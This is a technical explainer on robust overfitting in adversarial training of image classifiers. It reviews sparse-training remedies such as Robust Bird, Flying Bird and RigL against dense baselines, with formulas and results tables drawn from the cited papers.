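# Sparsity as a remedy for robust overfitting in adversarial training

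## What is robust overfitting, and what is a sparse network?

Small changes to an image, often too small for a person to notice, can make an otherwise accurate neural network misclassify it. Researchers call the altered images adversarial examples, and they measure a network's robustness by how often it still classifies images correctly when an attacker perturbs them. The standard defence is adversarial training, in which an algorithm perturbs the training images at every step to raise the network's loss, and the network then trains on the perturbed images. This improves robustness at first, but if training continues long enough, robustness on new images begins to fall while robustness on the training images still rises. This late decline is called robust overfitting. One proposed remedy is to train a sparse network, in which most of the weights stay at zero.

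### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that nearly all later work uses:

$$L_{\text{worst}}(\theta, x, y) = \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\big[ L_{\text{worst}}(\theta, x, y) \big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its label, $\theta$ the network's weights, $L$ the loss, and $\delta$ a perturbation from the set $\mathcal{S}$ of changes the attacker can make. The inner maximization, in the first line, searches for the perturbation that gives the current network the highest loss, $L_{\text{worst}}$. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to make this worst-case loss low. The expectation is over all images the network might be given, but training can only average over the available images, so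 the network can overfit by reaching a low worst-case loss on those images but not on others.

The set $\mathcal{S}$ is usually an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\epsilon$, so the attacker may change each pixel value by at most $\epsilon$. Some experiments use an $\ell_2$ ball instead, which limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation.

For a large network no practical method solves the inner problem exactly, so training relies on an approximation, projected gradient descent (PGD). For the $\ell_\infty$ ball it repeats two lines, which Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, set out as follows:

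$$\delta \leftarrow \delta + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\, \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\big)$$

$$\delta \leftarrow \max(\min(\delta, \epsilon), -\epsilon)$$

The perturbation starts at zero or at a random point inside the ball. The first line changes every pixel value by $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss. The second line clips any value that has left the permitted range. After a fixed number of rounds, $x+\delta$ becomes a training example, and an ordinary gradient step updates the weights. The number in names like PGD-10 and PGD-20 is the number of rounds. Each round needs its own gradient computation, so training with $N$ rounds typically takes about $N$ times as long as ordinary training. This is why methods that promise faster adversarial training attract interest even before anyone considers their robustness.

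To test how good the approximation is, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that a network able to withstand PGD would withstand any attack that uses only gradients of the loss. This is unproven, so careful evaluations also use AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks that measures robustness more reliably than PGD alone.

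### The usual experiment

Most of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a small benchmark of 60,000 colour images in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels. The usual maximum perturbation is $\epsilon = 8/255$ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which means the attacker may shift each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

Later papers copy the training recipe from *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020). Training lasts 200 epochs, or passes through the training set. PGD takes ten steps of size 2/255. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, starts at 0.1 and drops by a factor of ten at epochs 100 and 150. The network is usually a ResNet-18, a convolutional network with about 11 million weights, or a much larger Wide ResNet.

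Clean accuracy is the percentage of unperturbed test images that the network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the percentage it still classifies correctly under a specified attack. Robust error is 100% minus robust accuracy.

### How robust overfitting came to light

Rice and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry's group with a Wide ResNet and tracked the test error throughout training. Robust test error fell sharply to 43.2% just after the first learning-rate cut, then rose to an average of 51.4% over the last five epochs, even though the robust loss on the training images kept falling. Nearly all of the training after epoch 100 made the network less robust on new images.

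They found the same pattern on three other datasets: SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100 (the same format as CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes) and ImageNet (over a million larger photographs in a thousand classes). The table gives their results for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, in percent. The clean and robust errors were measured at the same two stages of training.

| Dataset | $\epsilon$ | Best robust error | Final robust error | Rise, in points | Clean error, best checkpoint | Clean error, final |
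|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 6.6 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 8.2 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 6.7 | 47.3 | 45.9 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 22.8 | 37.0 | 50.5 |

The ImageNet row looks the most dramatic but deserves the least weight. Rice and colleagues trained networks from scratch for the other datasets, but for ImageNet they continued training a released robust model. The ImageNet curves were also noisy, with a standard deviation of almost nine points in the final robust error. The other three rows agree fairly well. Under $\ell_2$ perturbations the rise was smaller: 1.2 points on SVHN, 2.7 on CIFAR-10 and 5.7 on CIFAR-100.

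Robust overfitting also occurred with other training recipes. With TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances clean against robust error, robust error on CIFAR-10 rose from 45.0% to 50.6%. Smoother learning-rate schedules gave smoother error curves, but robust error still turned upward, and the best checkpoints were worse than those of the abrupt schedule. Rice and colleagues also found robust overfitting at every network width they tried, and an $\ell_1$ penalty on the weights reduced it but did not eliminate it.

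Later groups have reproduced the finding many times. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 variant for 200 epochs. Its robust accuracy peaked at 47.8% at epoch 108 and fell to 42.5% by the end. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, used a different attack and trained for only 100 epochs, and robust accuracy still fell from 45.81% to 41.73% with stochastic gradient descent, the usual optimizer. Robust accuracy varies between papers because they use different architectures, attacks and training sets, so it is safest to compare networks from the same paper.

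### Why this is odd

Ordinary training rarely behaves like this. Practitioners commonly use networks with far more weights than training images and train them for as long as is practical, because test performance tends to keep improving even after the network fits the training set perfectly. The clean-error columns above show a slight version of this effect in adversarial training. On SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, clean error improved slightly over the same epochs in which robust error got worse, so clean accuracy alone gave no reason to stop training.

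Robust overfitting also depends on the size of the perturbation, and is worst near the conventional setting of $\epsilon = 8/255$. When Wei and colleagues trained with $\epsilon = 2/255$, which is closer to ordinary training, robust accuracy declined much less than at 8/255. The decline was also smaller at larger perturbations. Between the best and last checkpoints, robust accuracy fell by 5.3 points at 8/255, 4.6 at 12/255 and 3.2 at 16/255.

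Robust overfitting is also distinct from catastrophic overfitting, the name Wong and colleagues gave to a sudden collapse in robust accuracy during training with a single-step attack. In one run by Pan (2026), described in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, robust accuracy fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch.

### Two measures, and what they leave out

Papers on the subject report two quantities, both in percentage points. The best-to-final drop compares two moments in the same run:

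$$\text{drop} = A_{\text{test}}(\text{best checkpoint}) - A_{\text{test}}(\text{last checkpoint})$$

where $A$ is robust accuracy and a checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights. In the CIFAR-10 run of Rice and colleagues it was 8.2 points. The robust generalization gap compares two sets of images at the same checkpoint:

$$\text{gap} = A_{\text{train}} - A_{\text{test}}$$

Both are differences, so either can shrink because the larger number fell. *Sparsity Winning Twice* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the paper that made the main case for sparsity as a remedy, contains an example. Alongside its sparse networks, it includes two networks trained on CIFAR-10 without sparsity: a full ResNet-18 and a smaller version with as many weights as a ResNet-18 keeps at 90% sparsity.

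| Network | Best robust accuracy (%) | Final robust accuracy (%) | Drop | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ResNet-18 | 51.10 | 43.61 | 7.49 | 38.82 |
| Small dense network | 46.81 | 45.48 | 1.33 | 13.86 |

By either measure, the small network shows almost no robust overfitting. This is probably because a network with few weights cannot fit the perturbed training images very well. That would lower its training accuracy, narrowing the gap between training and test accuracy, and would also keep its robust accuracy from rising far, leaving less to lose later in training. The small network's best checkpoint is 4.29 points less robust than the full network's best, but at the last epoch the small network is 1.87 points more robust.

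Changing the optimizer can also reduce the drop in robust accuracy while lowering its best value, even with the number of weights held constant. Yan and colleagues found that robust accuracy dropped by only 1.01 points with AdamW, an optimizer that adapts its step size to each weight, compared with 4.08 points with stochastic gradient descent. But AdamW's best robust accuracy was 39.64%, compared with 45.81% for stochastic gradient descent, which makes it the worse choice for robustness. Any paper that reports a smaller drop or a smaller gap should therefore also report the best robust accuracy.

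### Masks and sparsity

A sparse network is an ordinary network with a pattern of zeros imposed on it. In the notation that Chen and colleagues use, a dense network $f(x;\theta)$ becomes $f(x; m \odot \theta)$, where the mask $m$ holds a one for every weight the network keeps and a zero for every weight it drops, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Sparsity is the fraction of weights at zero. Evci, Gale and colleagues (2019), in *Rigging the Lottery*, write it as

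$$S = \frac{\sum_l s^l N^l}{N}$$

with $s^l$ the sparsity of layer $l$, $N^l$ the number of weights in that layer and $N$ the total. At 90% sparsity a tenth of the weights remain. As the formula allows, the layers need not be equally sparse, and a common choice thins out the large layers more than the small ones.

With static sparsity, the researcher chooses a mask before the main training run and keeps it fixed. The mask may be random or based on some measure of which weights matter. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025), a survey, says that fixed masks are simple and require little computation but generally reduce accuracy.

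Dynamic sparse training lets the mask change while the weights train. *Dynamic Sparse Training of Diagonally Sparse Networks* (2025) describes the usual loop: train the sparse network for a few iterations, remove the connections that seem least important, add the same or a similar number elsewhere, and repeat. A weight removed early can therefore return later.

In ordinary training, sparsity usually reduces accuracy, but less so when the mask changes during training. On ImageNet, Evci and colleagues reached 76.8% accuracy with a dense ResNet-50. At 90% sparsity, a static mask gave 65.8% and their dynamic method gave 72.0%, or 75.7% with five times as many training steps. Advocates of sparsity in adversarial training hope that removing weights will improve robustness on new images, although experience with ordinary training suggests that the best one can do is limit the loss in performance.

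### Early stopping and weight averaging

Two remedies for robust overfitting work on dense networks and add little computation. One is early stopping, which keeps the checkpoint that is most robust on held-out validation images. In experiments by Rice and colleagues, 1,000 such images were enough to find a checkpoint almost as good as the best one in hindsight. The finished model therefore avoids most of the drop in robustness between the best and final checkpoints.

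Weight averaging takes the mean of many sets of weights that training passes through and uses that mean as the final model. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, introduced stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which keeps the learning rate constant or cyclical late in training and gives equal weight to every set of weights it collects:

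$$w_{\text{SWA}} \leftarrow \frac{w_{\text{SWA}} \cdot n + w}{n+1}$$

where $n$ counts the sets already in the average. An exponential moving average favours recent weights instead. After every update it computes $\bar{w} \leftarrow \tau \bar{w} + (1-\tau) w$, with $\tau$ just below one; Pan uses 0.9995, which gives the average a memory of roughly 2,000 updates. Either version needs one extra copy of the weights and very little computation.

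*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still lists robust overfitting as a central failure mode of adversarial training, one that early stopping and weight averaging only partly relieve. Another remedy could therefore be useful, but it has to add to what these two already provide.

### Two claims to keep apart

Chen and colleagues argue that sparse networks shrink the robust generalization gap, lose less robustness late in training, match or exceed the accuracy of dense networks, and take less computation to train. Whether they are right about accuracy depends on which dense network is used for comparison. The weaker claim is that a sparse network beats a dense network trained to the end, which had a robust accuracy of 43.61% on their CIFAR-10 benchmark. The stronger claim is that it beats a well-trained dense network. Early stopping alone raises the dense network's robust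 accuracy to 51.10%, and weight averaging or additional training data may raise it further.

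## How do the sparse adversarial training methods work?

Chen and colleagues proposed three methods. Robust Bird finds a mask and then keeps it throughout adversarial training. Flying Bird rewires the network during training, and Flying Bird+ also changes how many weights the network has. The rewiring follows algorithms other groups had developed for ordinary training.

### Removing and regrowing connections

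Dynamic methods all repeatedly train the network, remove some connections and add others. Most keep the total number of weights constant. The methods differ mainly in how they choose the new connections.

Sparse evolutionary training (SET) chooses them at random. Mocanu, Mocanu and colleagues (2017), in *Scalable Training of Artificial Neural Networks with Adaptive Sparse Connectivity*, start from a random graph in which a connection between a neuron in layer $k$ and a neuron in the layer below exists with probability

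$$p = \frac{\varepsilon\,(n^k + n^{k-1})}{n^k\, n^{k-1}}$$

where $n^k$ is the number of neurons in layer $k$ and $\varepsilon$ is a constant that sets the overall sparsity. With $\varepsilon = 20$, two layers of 100 neurons start with 40% of their possible connections, and two layers of 1,000 neurons start with only 4%. After every epoch SET removes the 30% of connections whose weights are closest to zero and adds as many new ones in random places.

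Mocanu's group also noticed an effect on overfitting, years before anyone described robust overfitting. They trained restricted Boltzmann machines, an older kind of generative network, on a dataset of DNA sequences. The performance of the fully connected versions peaked within a few epochs and then got worse, while that of the SET versions stayed almost level. But networks with a fixed random mask were also stable in almost all cases, and the group attributed the stability to the small number of weights. Some of the benefit of the adversarial methods may likewise come from having few weights, whether or not the connections change during training.

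RigL, from Evci and colleagues, also removes the smallest weights but uses the gradient to decide which connections to add. At each update it computes the gradient of the loss for every possible connection, including the missing ones. A missing connection has a weight of zero, but its gradient still shows how quickly the loss would fall if that weight could change. RigL activates the missing connections whose gradients are largest in magnitude. On ImageNet at 90% sparsity, SET reached 69.6% accuracy, better than a static mask but 2.4 points below RigL.

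RigL normally updates the mask every 100 training steps, and it replaces fewer connections as training goes on. At step $t$ the fraction it replaces is

$$f(t) = \frac{\alpha}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T_{\text{end}}}\right)$$

with $\alpha = 0.3$ at the start. $T_{\text{end}}$ is the step at which rewiring stops, roughly three-quarters of the way through training.

A drawback of gradient growth is that it explores fewer of the possible masks than random growth does. *Selfish Sparse RNN Training* (2021) compared pairs of networks that started with very different masks, and found that gradient growth steadily made the two masks more similar, whereas random growth left them as different as before. On ImageNet, though, random growth's wider exploration did not make up for its poorer choices.

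RigL starts each new weight at zero, so adding a connection does not change the network's output. It picks connections with large gradients, so the new weights should still move away from zero quickly. Evci's group also tried random starting values and small steps along the gradient, but neither worked better. In language models, new weights can still cause problems because they have no optimizer history. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) explains that they often receive excessively large updates as a result, which a warm-up period can reduce. The problem is probably milder in the experiments of Chen and colleagues, who used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which does not rescale each step by the size of past gradients.

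### One update on ten weights

A hypothetical layer has ten possible connections and 60% sparsity, so four are active. With an update ratio of 50%, the algorithm replaces two of them. A dash marks a missing connection.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight before | 0.80 | – | – | −0.05 | – | −0.60 | – | – | 0.10 | – |
| Gradient | 0.02 | −0.30 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.01 | −0.04 | 0.45 | −0.10 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
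| Weight after the update | 0.80 | 0 | – | – | – | −0.60 | 0 | – | – | – |
| After one training step | 0.798 | 0.030 | – | – | – | −0.596 | −0.045 | – | – | – |

The two smallest active weights are at positions 4 and 9, so the algorithm removes them. Among the six positions that were empty before the update, positions 7 and 2 have the largest gradients in absolute value, so the algorithm activates them with initial weights of zero. The last row shows one plain gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1, assuming the gradients have not changed.

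To first order, the change in the loss is the sum of each weight's change times its gradient. By this estimate, removing the two old connections raises the loss by about 0.015. Removing position 4, which had a tiny weight but a large gradient, raises it by 0.0175, and removing position 9 lowers it by 0.003. The first step on the two new connections lowers the loss by about 0.029. Removing small weights usually raises the loss only slightly, as Chen and colleagues argue, but ranking weights by size ignores the gradient and can be wrong about a particular weight.

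The three rewiring methods would choose new connections for this layer differently. Flying Bird makes the choice shown in the table because it only activates connections that were missing before the update. RigL's published rule also lets it reactivate a connection it has just removed, so it would choose positions 7 and 4. SET would add two connections at random. In adversarial training, the gradients come from the loss on perturbed images, so a method that uses gradients to choose new connections favours those that would help against the current attack.

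### Robust Bird

Robust Bird builds on the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large, randomly initialized network contains small subnetworks, called winning tickets, that can reach about the same accuracy when trained alone. Researchers originally found winning tickets by training the whole network, pruning it and training again, often several times. Xu, Fu and colleagues found in *Drawing Early-Bird Tickets* that winning tickets emerge very early in training, which makes most of that work unnecessary.

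Chen and colleagues apply the idea as follows:

1. Train the dense network for an epoch on ordinary, unperturbed images.
2. Compute a mask that keeps only the largest weights, for example the top tenth for 90% sparsity. The dense network goes on training with all its weights.
3. Measure the Hamming distance between this mask and the previous epoch's, which is the number of positions where they differ.
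4. Repeat until the last several distances are all below 0.1.
5. Return the selected weights to their initial values, discard the others, and train the sparse network adversarially for 200 epochs.

Since the threshold is 0.1, the distance must be a fraction, though the description doesn't make clear what it is a fraction of. If it is a fraction of all the weights, the rule is rather lax at high sparsity. Two masks that each keep 10% of the weights differ in at most 20% of positions, so they pass if they share more than half of their kept weights. At 95% sparsity, even two masks with no kept weights in common are only 0.1 apart, so the search would end almost as soon as it had stored enough masks to compare.

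Surprisingly, ordinary training finds a good mask for adversarial training. Chen and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, comparing masks from ordinary training, ten-step PGD training, and Fast AT, a form of adversarial training that needs less compute and uses a single attack step. They then gave all the sparse networks the same adversarial training. The table gives robust and clean accuracy in percent.

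| Sparsity | Training used to find the mask | Best robust | Final robust | Clean, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Ordinary | 25.83 | 23.40 | 49.35 |
| 90% | Fast AT | 25.15 | 22.88 | 51.00 |
| 90% | PGD-10 | 25.34 | 22.96 | 52.01 |
| 95% | Ordinary | 24.77 | 24.12 | 49.88 |
| 95% | Fast AT | 23.50 | 22.46 | 41.67 |
| 95% | PGD-10 | 24.44 | 23.77 | 49.30 |

Masks from ordinary training gave the highest robust accuracy at both sparsities, but they led the PGD masks by less than half a point, and the table doesn't include the spread over repeated runs. At 90% sparsity they also lost 2.66 points of clean accuracy at the best checkpoint. It is safer to conclude that searching for masks with ordinary training works about as well as searching with PGD, and takes less compute. Chen's group suggest that ordinary training helps because the network learns faster without an attacker,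 so its important connections stand out sooner.

Other researchers have used adversarial training for the search instead. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Robust Early-Bird Tickets* (2022) describes a method that removes whole attention heads and neurons from networks with attention layers. It compares masks every twentieth of an epoch and stops once they have stayed stable for five comparisons in a row. *Adversarial Pruning*, a 2024 survey by Piras, Pintor and colleagues, also lists Robust Bird's search as adversarial, but the example command in Chen and colleagues' released code uses ordinary training for the search and PGD only afterwards.

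### Flying Bird

If a static mask removes a useful connection, training cannot restore it. Flying Bird avoids this problem by applying RigL's cycle during adversarial training. It starts from a random mask, so it needs no search. It sets only the density of each layer in advance, using a formula called Ideal Gas Quotas, which is based on an analogy with physics.

Every 2,000 training iterations, Flying Bird removes the smallest weights and activates the same number of missing connections. It chooses those with the largest gradients and sets their initial weights to zero. The update ratio $k$ starts at 50% and falls along a cosine curve. The 50% must refer to existing connections, because at 80% sparsity only a fifth of all possible connections exist.

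The long interval allows only about 35 updates in 200 epochs. Chen and colleagues hold out a tenth of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images for validation and train on the rest in batches of 128, so an epoch takes 352 iterations and an update comes about every 5.7 epochs. RigL updates twenty times as often. One advantage of waiting longer is that new weights, which start at zero, have time to grow. If the next update came too soon, they would still be among the smallest and would be removed first.

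Some of the settings follow *Do We Actually Need Dense Over-Parameterization?* (2021), which also gives a reason for rewiring. A sparse network has few connections at any one moment, but rewiring lets it try many different ones over a training run. The paper calls this in-time over-parameterization, and the idea is that the network may get some of the benefit of a large set of weights without holding them all at once.

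Connections change position within each layer, but the layer's density apparently stays the same. Flying Bird uses the same number of operations per image, to within rounding, as a static network with the same initial densities, which would be unlikely if weights moved between layers.

### Flying Bird+

Flying Bird+ also lets the number of weights change. After each epoch, it records the robust generalization gap, here between training and validation images, and the robust loss on the validation images. At each update, if the gap has widened in most of the recent epochs (for instance, more than three of the last five), a sign of overfitting, the method removes slightly more connections than usual. A second rule adds slightly more connections when the network seems too small.

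Chen and colleagues give two versions of the second rule. In their main text, the method adds extra connections when the validation loss has stayed unchanged in most of the recent epochs, which they interpret as underfitting. In their pseudocode, it adds them when the validation loss has increased in most of the recent epochs, and a note in the appendix confirms that the algorithm counts increases. The two versions would behave quite differently. Validation loss tends to rise during robust overfitting, as the gap widens, so the pseudocode version would often remove extra connections and add extra ones in the same update.

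The pseudocode sets the two ratios as

$$p = (1 + \delta_p)\,k, \qquad g = (1 + \delta_g)\,k$$

where $p$ is the share of connections to remove and $g$ the share to add. The default increments are $\delta_p = 0.4\%$ and $\delta_g = 0.05\%$. When a rule does not apply, its ratio is simply $k$.

The network shrinks even when both rules apply, because the pruning increment is eight times the growth increment. A ResNet-18 at 80% sparsity has about 2.2 million weights. At $k = 50\%$, Flying Bird would remove 1.1 million and add 1.1 million. When both rules apply, Flying Bird+ removes an extra 4,400 and adds an extra 550, a net loss of 3,850. It would take eight updates with growth alone to undo one with pruning alone. The "80%" in the tables is therefore only the sparsity at which Flying Bird+ starts, which the captions of the ablation tables call the initial sparsity.

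The reported networks shrank far more than the printed increments allow. With about 35 updates and an average $k$ near 25%, those increments could remove at most about 3.5% of the remaining weights, raising sparsity from 80% to 80.7%. Yet on CIFAR-10, Flying Bird+ started at 80% sparsity and ended with half as many operations per image as Flying Bird at 80%, and fewer than Flying Bird at 90%. If every layer shrank in proportion, its final sparsity was about 90%. Chen and colleagues may have applied the increments differently from how they printed them, or updated more often. Either way, comparing Flying Bird+ with another method "at 80%" partly compares different sparsities.

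Flying Bird+ also requires held-out images throughout training. Early stopping uses the same kind of data and much the same signal, but only to choose a checkpoint, not to change the network's size.

### Initial densities and update frequency

Chen and colleagues varied two settings of Flying Bird+ on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. They first tried six ways of choosing the initial layer densities. Uniform density gives every layer the same density. ERK (Erdős–Rényi-Kernel) adapts SET's formula to convolutional layers and makes larger layers sparser. SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow are pruning methods that score the weights before training, and Chen and colleagues used them to set the layer densities. SNIP, for example, scores a weight by the product of its value and its gradient. Accuracies are in percent and drops in percentage points.

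| Initial densities | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 49.09 | 46.96 | 2.13 |
| ERK | 50.57 | 47.70 | 2.87 |
| GraSP | 50.76 | 47.88 | 2.88 |
| SynFlow | 50.56 | 48.75 | 1.81 |
| SNIP | 51.30 | 49.17 | 2.13 |
| Ideal Gas Quotas | 50.88 | 49.27 | 1.61 |

Uniform density was clearly the worst choice, scoring more than two points below SNIP and Ideal Gas Quotas on both measures. Those two performed about equally well. Chen's group call SNIP superior, based on its best checkpoint, but used Ideal Gas Quotas for their main experiments.

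This whole table is most likely for 90% initial sparsity, although its caption gives 80%. The row for Ideal Gas Quotas repeats every accuracy in the main results for Flying Bird+ at 90%, to two decimals, while the main results at 80% are different (51.70% best and 47.51% final).

Densities are also hard to compare because the same number of weights can require very different amounts of computation depending on their layers. A weight in an early convolutional layer takes part in more operations. *[Reproducibility Report] Rigging the Lottery* (2021), a replication of RigL in ordinary training, found that ERK beat a random distribution with the same number of weights but lost to one with the same number of operations. Chen's ablation fixes only the initial number of weights.

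The other ablation varied the interval between updates. The second column below is calculated from the batch size and the length of training.

| Iterations between updates | Approximate number of updates | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 700 | 50.32 | 49.02 | 1.30 |
| 500 | 140 | 50.57 | 48.37 | 2.20 |
| 1,000 | 70 | 50.99 | 48.34 | 2.65 |
| 2,000 | 35 | 51.19 | 48.39 | 2.80 |
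| 5,000 | 14 | 50.39 | 48.49 | 1.90 |
| 10,000 | 7 | 50.08 | 48.02 | 2.06 |

Chen and colleagues adopted an update interval of 2,000, which gave the highest peak accuracy but also the largest drop from that peak. The shortest interval gave the smallest drop and the highest final accuracy, but that may have little to do with rewiring. Flying Bird+ can shrink the network at every update, and over 700 updates even the printed increments could remove half of the weights, so a run with frequent updates may have ended with a much smaller network. Testing plain Flying Bird, which keeps the network's size constant, would have better isolated the effect of rewiring.

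This table is also hard to reconcile with the others. The row for 2,000 iterations should match the main results for Flying Bird+, but it doesn't at either 80% or 90% sparsity. The row for 10,000 iterations has the same robust accuracies as a static SynFlow network at 90% in the main table, but different clean accuracies. That could be a coincidence or a copying error. Accuracy varies by only about one point across all six intervals, so the table is weak evidence for choosing any particular one.

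### Sampling the connections

A year before the Flying Bird paper, Özdenizci and Legenstein (2021) combined rewiring with adversarial training in *Training Adversarially Robust Sparse Networks via Bayesian Connectivity Sampling*. They sample the mask and the weights together from a probability distribution. The approach comes from *Deep Rewiring* (2017), which applied it to ordinary training.

Each possible connection $i$ has a fixed sign $s_i$, either $+1$ or $-1$, and a learned number $\theta_i$. Its weight is

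$$w_i = s_i \max(\theta_i, 0)$$

While $\theta_i$ is positive, it is the size of the weight. If training pushes $\theta_i$ below zero, where the weight would have changed sign, the algorithm removes the connection and activates another at random to keep the total number constant. Unlike in RigL, a small weight can survive as long as its $\theta_i$ stays positive.

The updates use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added noise:

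$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\eta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta \big[\log p(\theta) + \log p(D \mid \theta)\big] + \mathcal{N}(0, \eta)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\mathcal{N}(0,\eta)$ is random noise with variance $\eta$. The prior $p(\theta)$ favours sparse connectivity. The other term normally measures how well the network fits the data $D$, but Özdenizci and Legenstein replace it with the adversarial training objective. With suitable step sizes, the noise makes the algorithm sample networks in proportion to their posterior probability, whereas plain gradient descent would settle on one. This sampling also adds and removes connections, so there is no separate schedule for updating them.

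The constraint applies to the network as a whole, so layers can gain or lose connections, and the method could do well just by finding good layer densities. To test this, Özdenizci and Legenstein trained a control network with the same number of connections in each layer as their method had arrived at, but with a mask that never changed. They also trained networks with an ordinary random static mask. From these comparisons on CIFAR-10, they concluded that the rearranging itself makes it possible to train a robust network that is sparse from the start.

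Their main result is that these networks were more robust than networks made by training a dense robust network and then pruning it. The pruning methods they outperformed include HYDRA, which learns a score for each weight's importance to robustness. They tested up to 99% sparsity. These comparisons, all between sparse networks, support rewiring as a way to build a small robust network. However, the work did not target robust overfitting, and a good sparse network may still be less robust than a dense one.

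### Related and later methods

Piras and colleagues found 26 methods for pruning a network while preserving its robustness, but only five prune during training, including Flying Bird and the Bayesian method. Another of the five, DNR, uses the momentum of the gradients to decide where to regrow connections. Because momentum averages over many steps, it should be less sensitive than RigL's rule to a single batch of images.

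No new prune-and-regrow method designed for adversarial training seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. *S2AP* (2025) improves on the older sequence of training a robust dense network, choosing a mask and then fine-tuning. During the mask search, it perturbs the importance scores and minimizes the robust loss under that perturbation, so that the loss is less sensitive to small changes in the scores. Özdenizci and Legenstein have returned to robust pretraining. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025), which they wrote with Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues, converts a pretrained robust network into a sparse spiking one, whose neurons communicate by brief pulses.

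Other recent papers also report that sparse networks are more robust, but they measure different kinds of robustness. In *Dynamic Sparse Training versus Dense Training* (2024), SET at 50% sparsity beat dense training on 18 of 19 kinds of image corruption, but an attacker doesn't choose corruptions such as blur or noise. *Robustness in sparse artificial neural networks trained with adaptive topology* (2026) concerns damage to the network itself, through lost connections and altered weights. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) includes PGD attacks, and a network at 80% sparsity withstood them better than a dense one at nearly every attack strength. But the method is meant to help networks cope with unfamiliar kinds of images, and the dense network had only ordinary training, so the result doesn't bear directly on robust overfitting.

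## How much does sparsity reduce robust overfitting in experiments?

Sparsity helps most at the end of a long training run, when the dense network has already lost much of its robustness to robust overfitting. Most of the evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who trained dense and sparse networks and reported the best and last checkpoints of each. On their main benchmark, the best sparse network was 5.7 points more robust than the dense one at the end of training. On the largest network they tried, sparsity made almost no difference.

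### The main comparison

Chen and colleagues trained every network for 200 epochs with PGD-10, following the recipe of Rice and colleagues, and attacked the test images with PGD-20 at the usual $\epsilon = 8/255$. They evaluated the best and final checkpoints on the test set, choosing the best by its robust accuracy on a held-out tenth of the training images. Rice and colleagues instead chose the checkpoint with the lowest test error, so the drops from best to final checkpoint in the two papers are not quite comparable.

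The tables give no error bars or repeated runs, but one configuration seems to appear twice. Robust Bird at 90% sparsity on CIFAR-100 finished at 23.40% in the comparison of mask searches, a drop of 2.43 points, and at 22.96% in a broader comparison of sparse methods, a drop of 1.69 points. Differences of less than a point between two methods are therefore hard to interpret.

On CIFAR-10, the dense ResNet-18 finished with a robust accuracy of 43.61%, 7.49 points below its best checkpoint. The table lists each sparse version's final robust accuracy in percent, with the drop from its best checkpoint in brackets. The first seven methods use a fixed mask. One-shot magnitude pruning takes its mask from the largest weights of a fully trained dense network, and Ideal Gas Quotas here means a random mask with the layer densities given by that formula.

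| Method | 80% sparsity | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mask | 43.97 (5.35) | 44.97 (2.12) | 44.18 (1.46) |
| One-shot magnitude pruning | 45.02 (5.14) | 46.11 (3.20) | 46.23 (0.85) |
| GraSP | 45.31 (4.85) | 46.80 (1.76) | 47.15 (1.43) |
| SNIP | 46.44 (4.02) | 47.85 (1.64) | 46.72 (1.46) |
| SynFlow | 46.91 (4.26) | 48.02 (2.06) | 48.22 (0.71) |
| Ideal Gas Quotas | 46.74 (4.38) | 48.05 (1.69) | 47.56 (1.26) |
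| Robust Bird | 46.10 (4.08) | 46.56 (2.53) | 46.48 (1.05) |
| Flying Bird | 46.37 (5.25) | 48.10 (2.87) | 48.46 (1.16) |
| Flying Bird+ (initial sparsity) | 47.51 (4.19) | 49.27 (1.61) | 48.84 (0.53) |

Every sparse network finished more robust than the dense one and lost less robustness late in training. Flying Bird+ starting at 90% sparsity did best. Its final robust accuracy was 5.66 points higher than the dense network's, and its drop after the peak was 5.88 points smaller, so the smaller drop accounts for its entire advantage. Its final clean accuracy was 82.65%, compared with 83.38% for the dense network. Starting at 95% sparsity lowered final clean accuracy further, to 80.28%.

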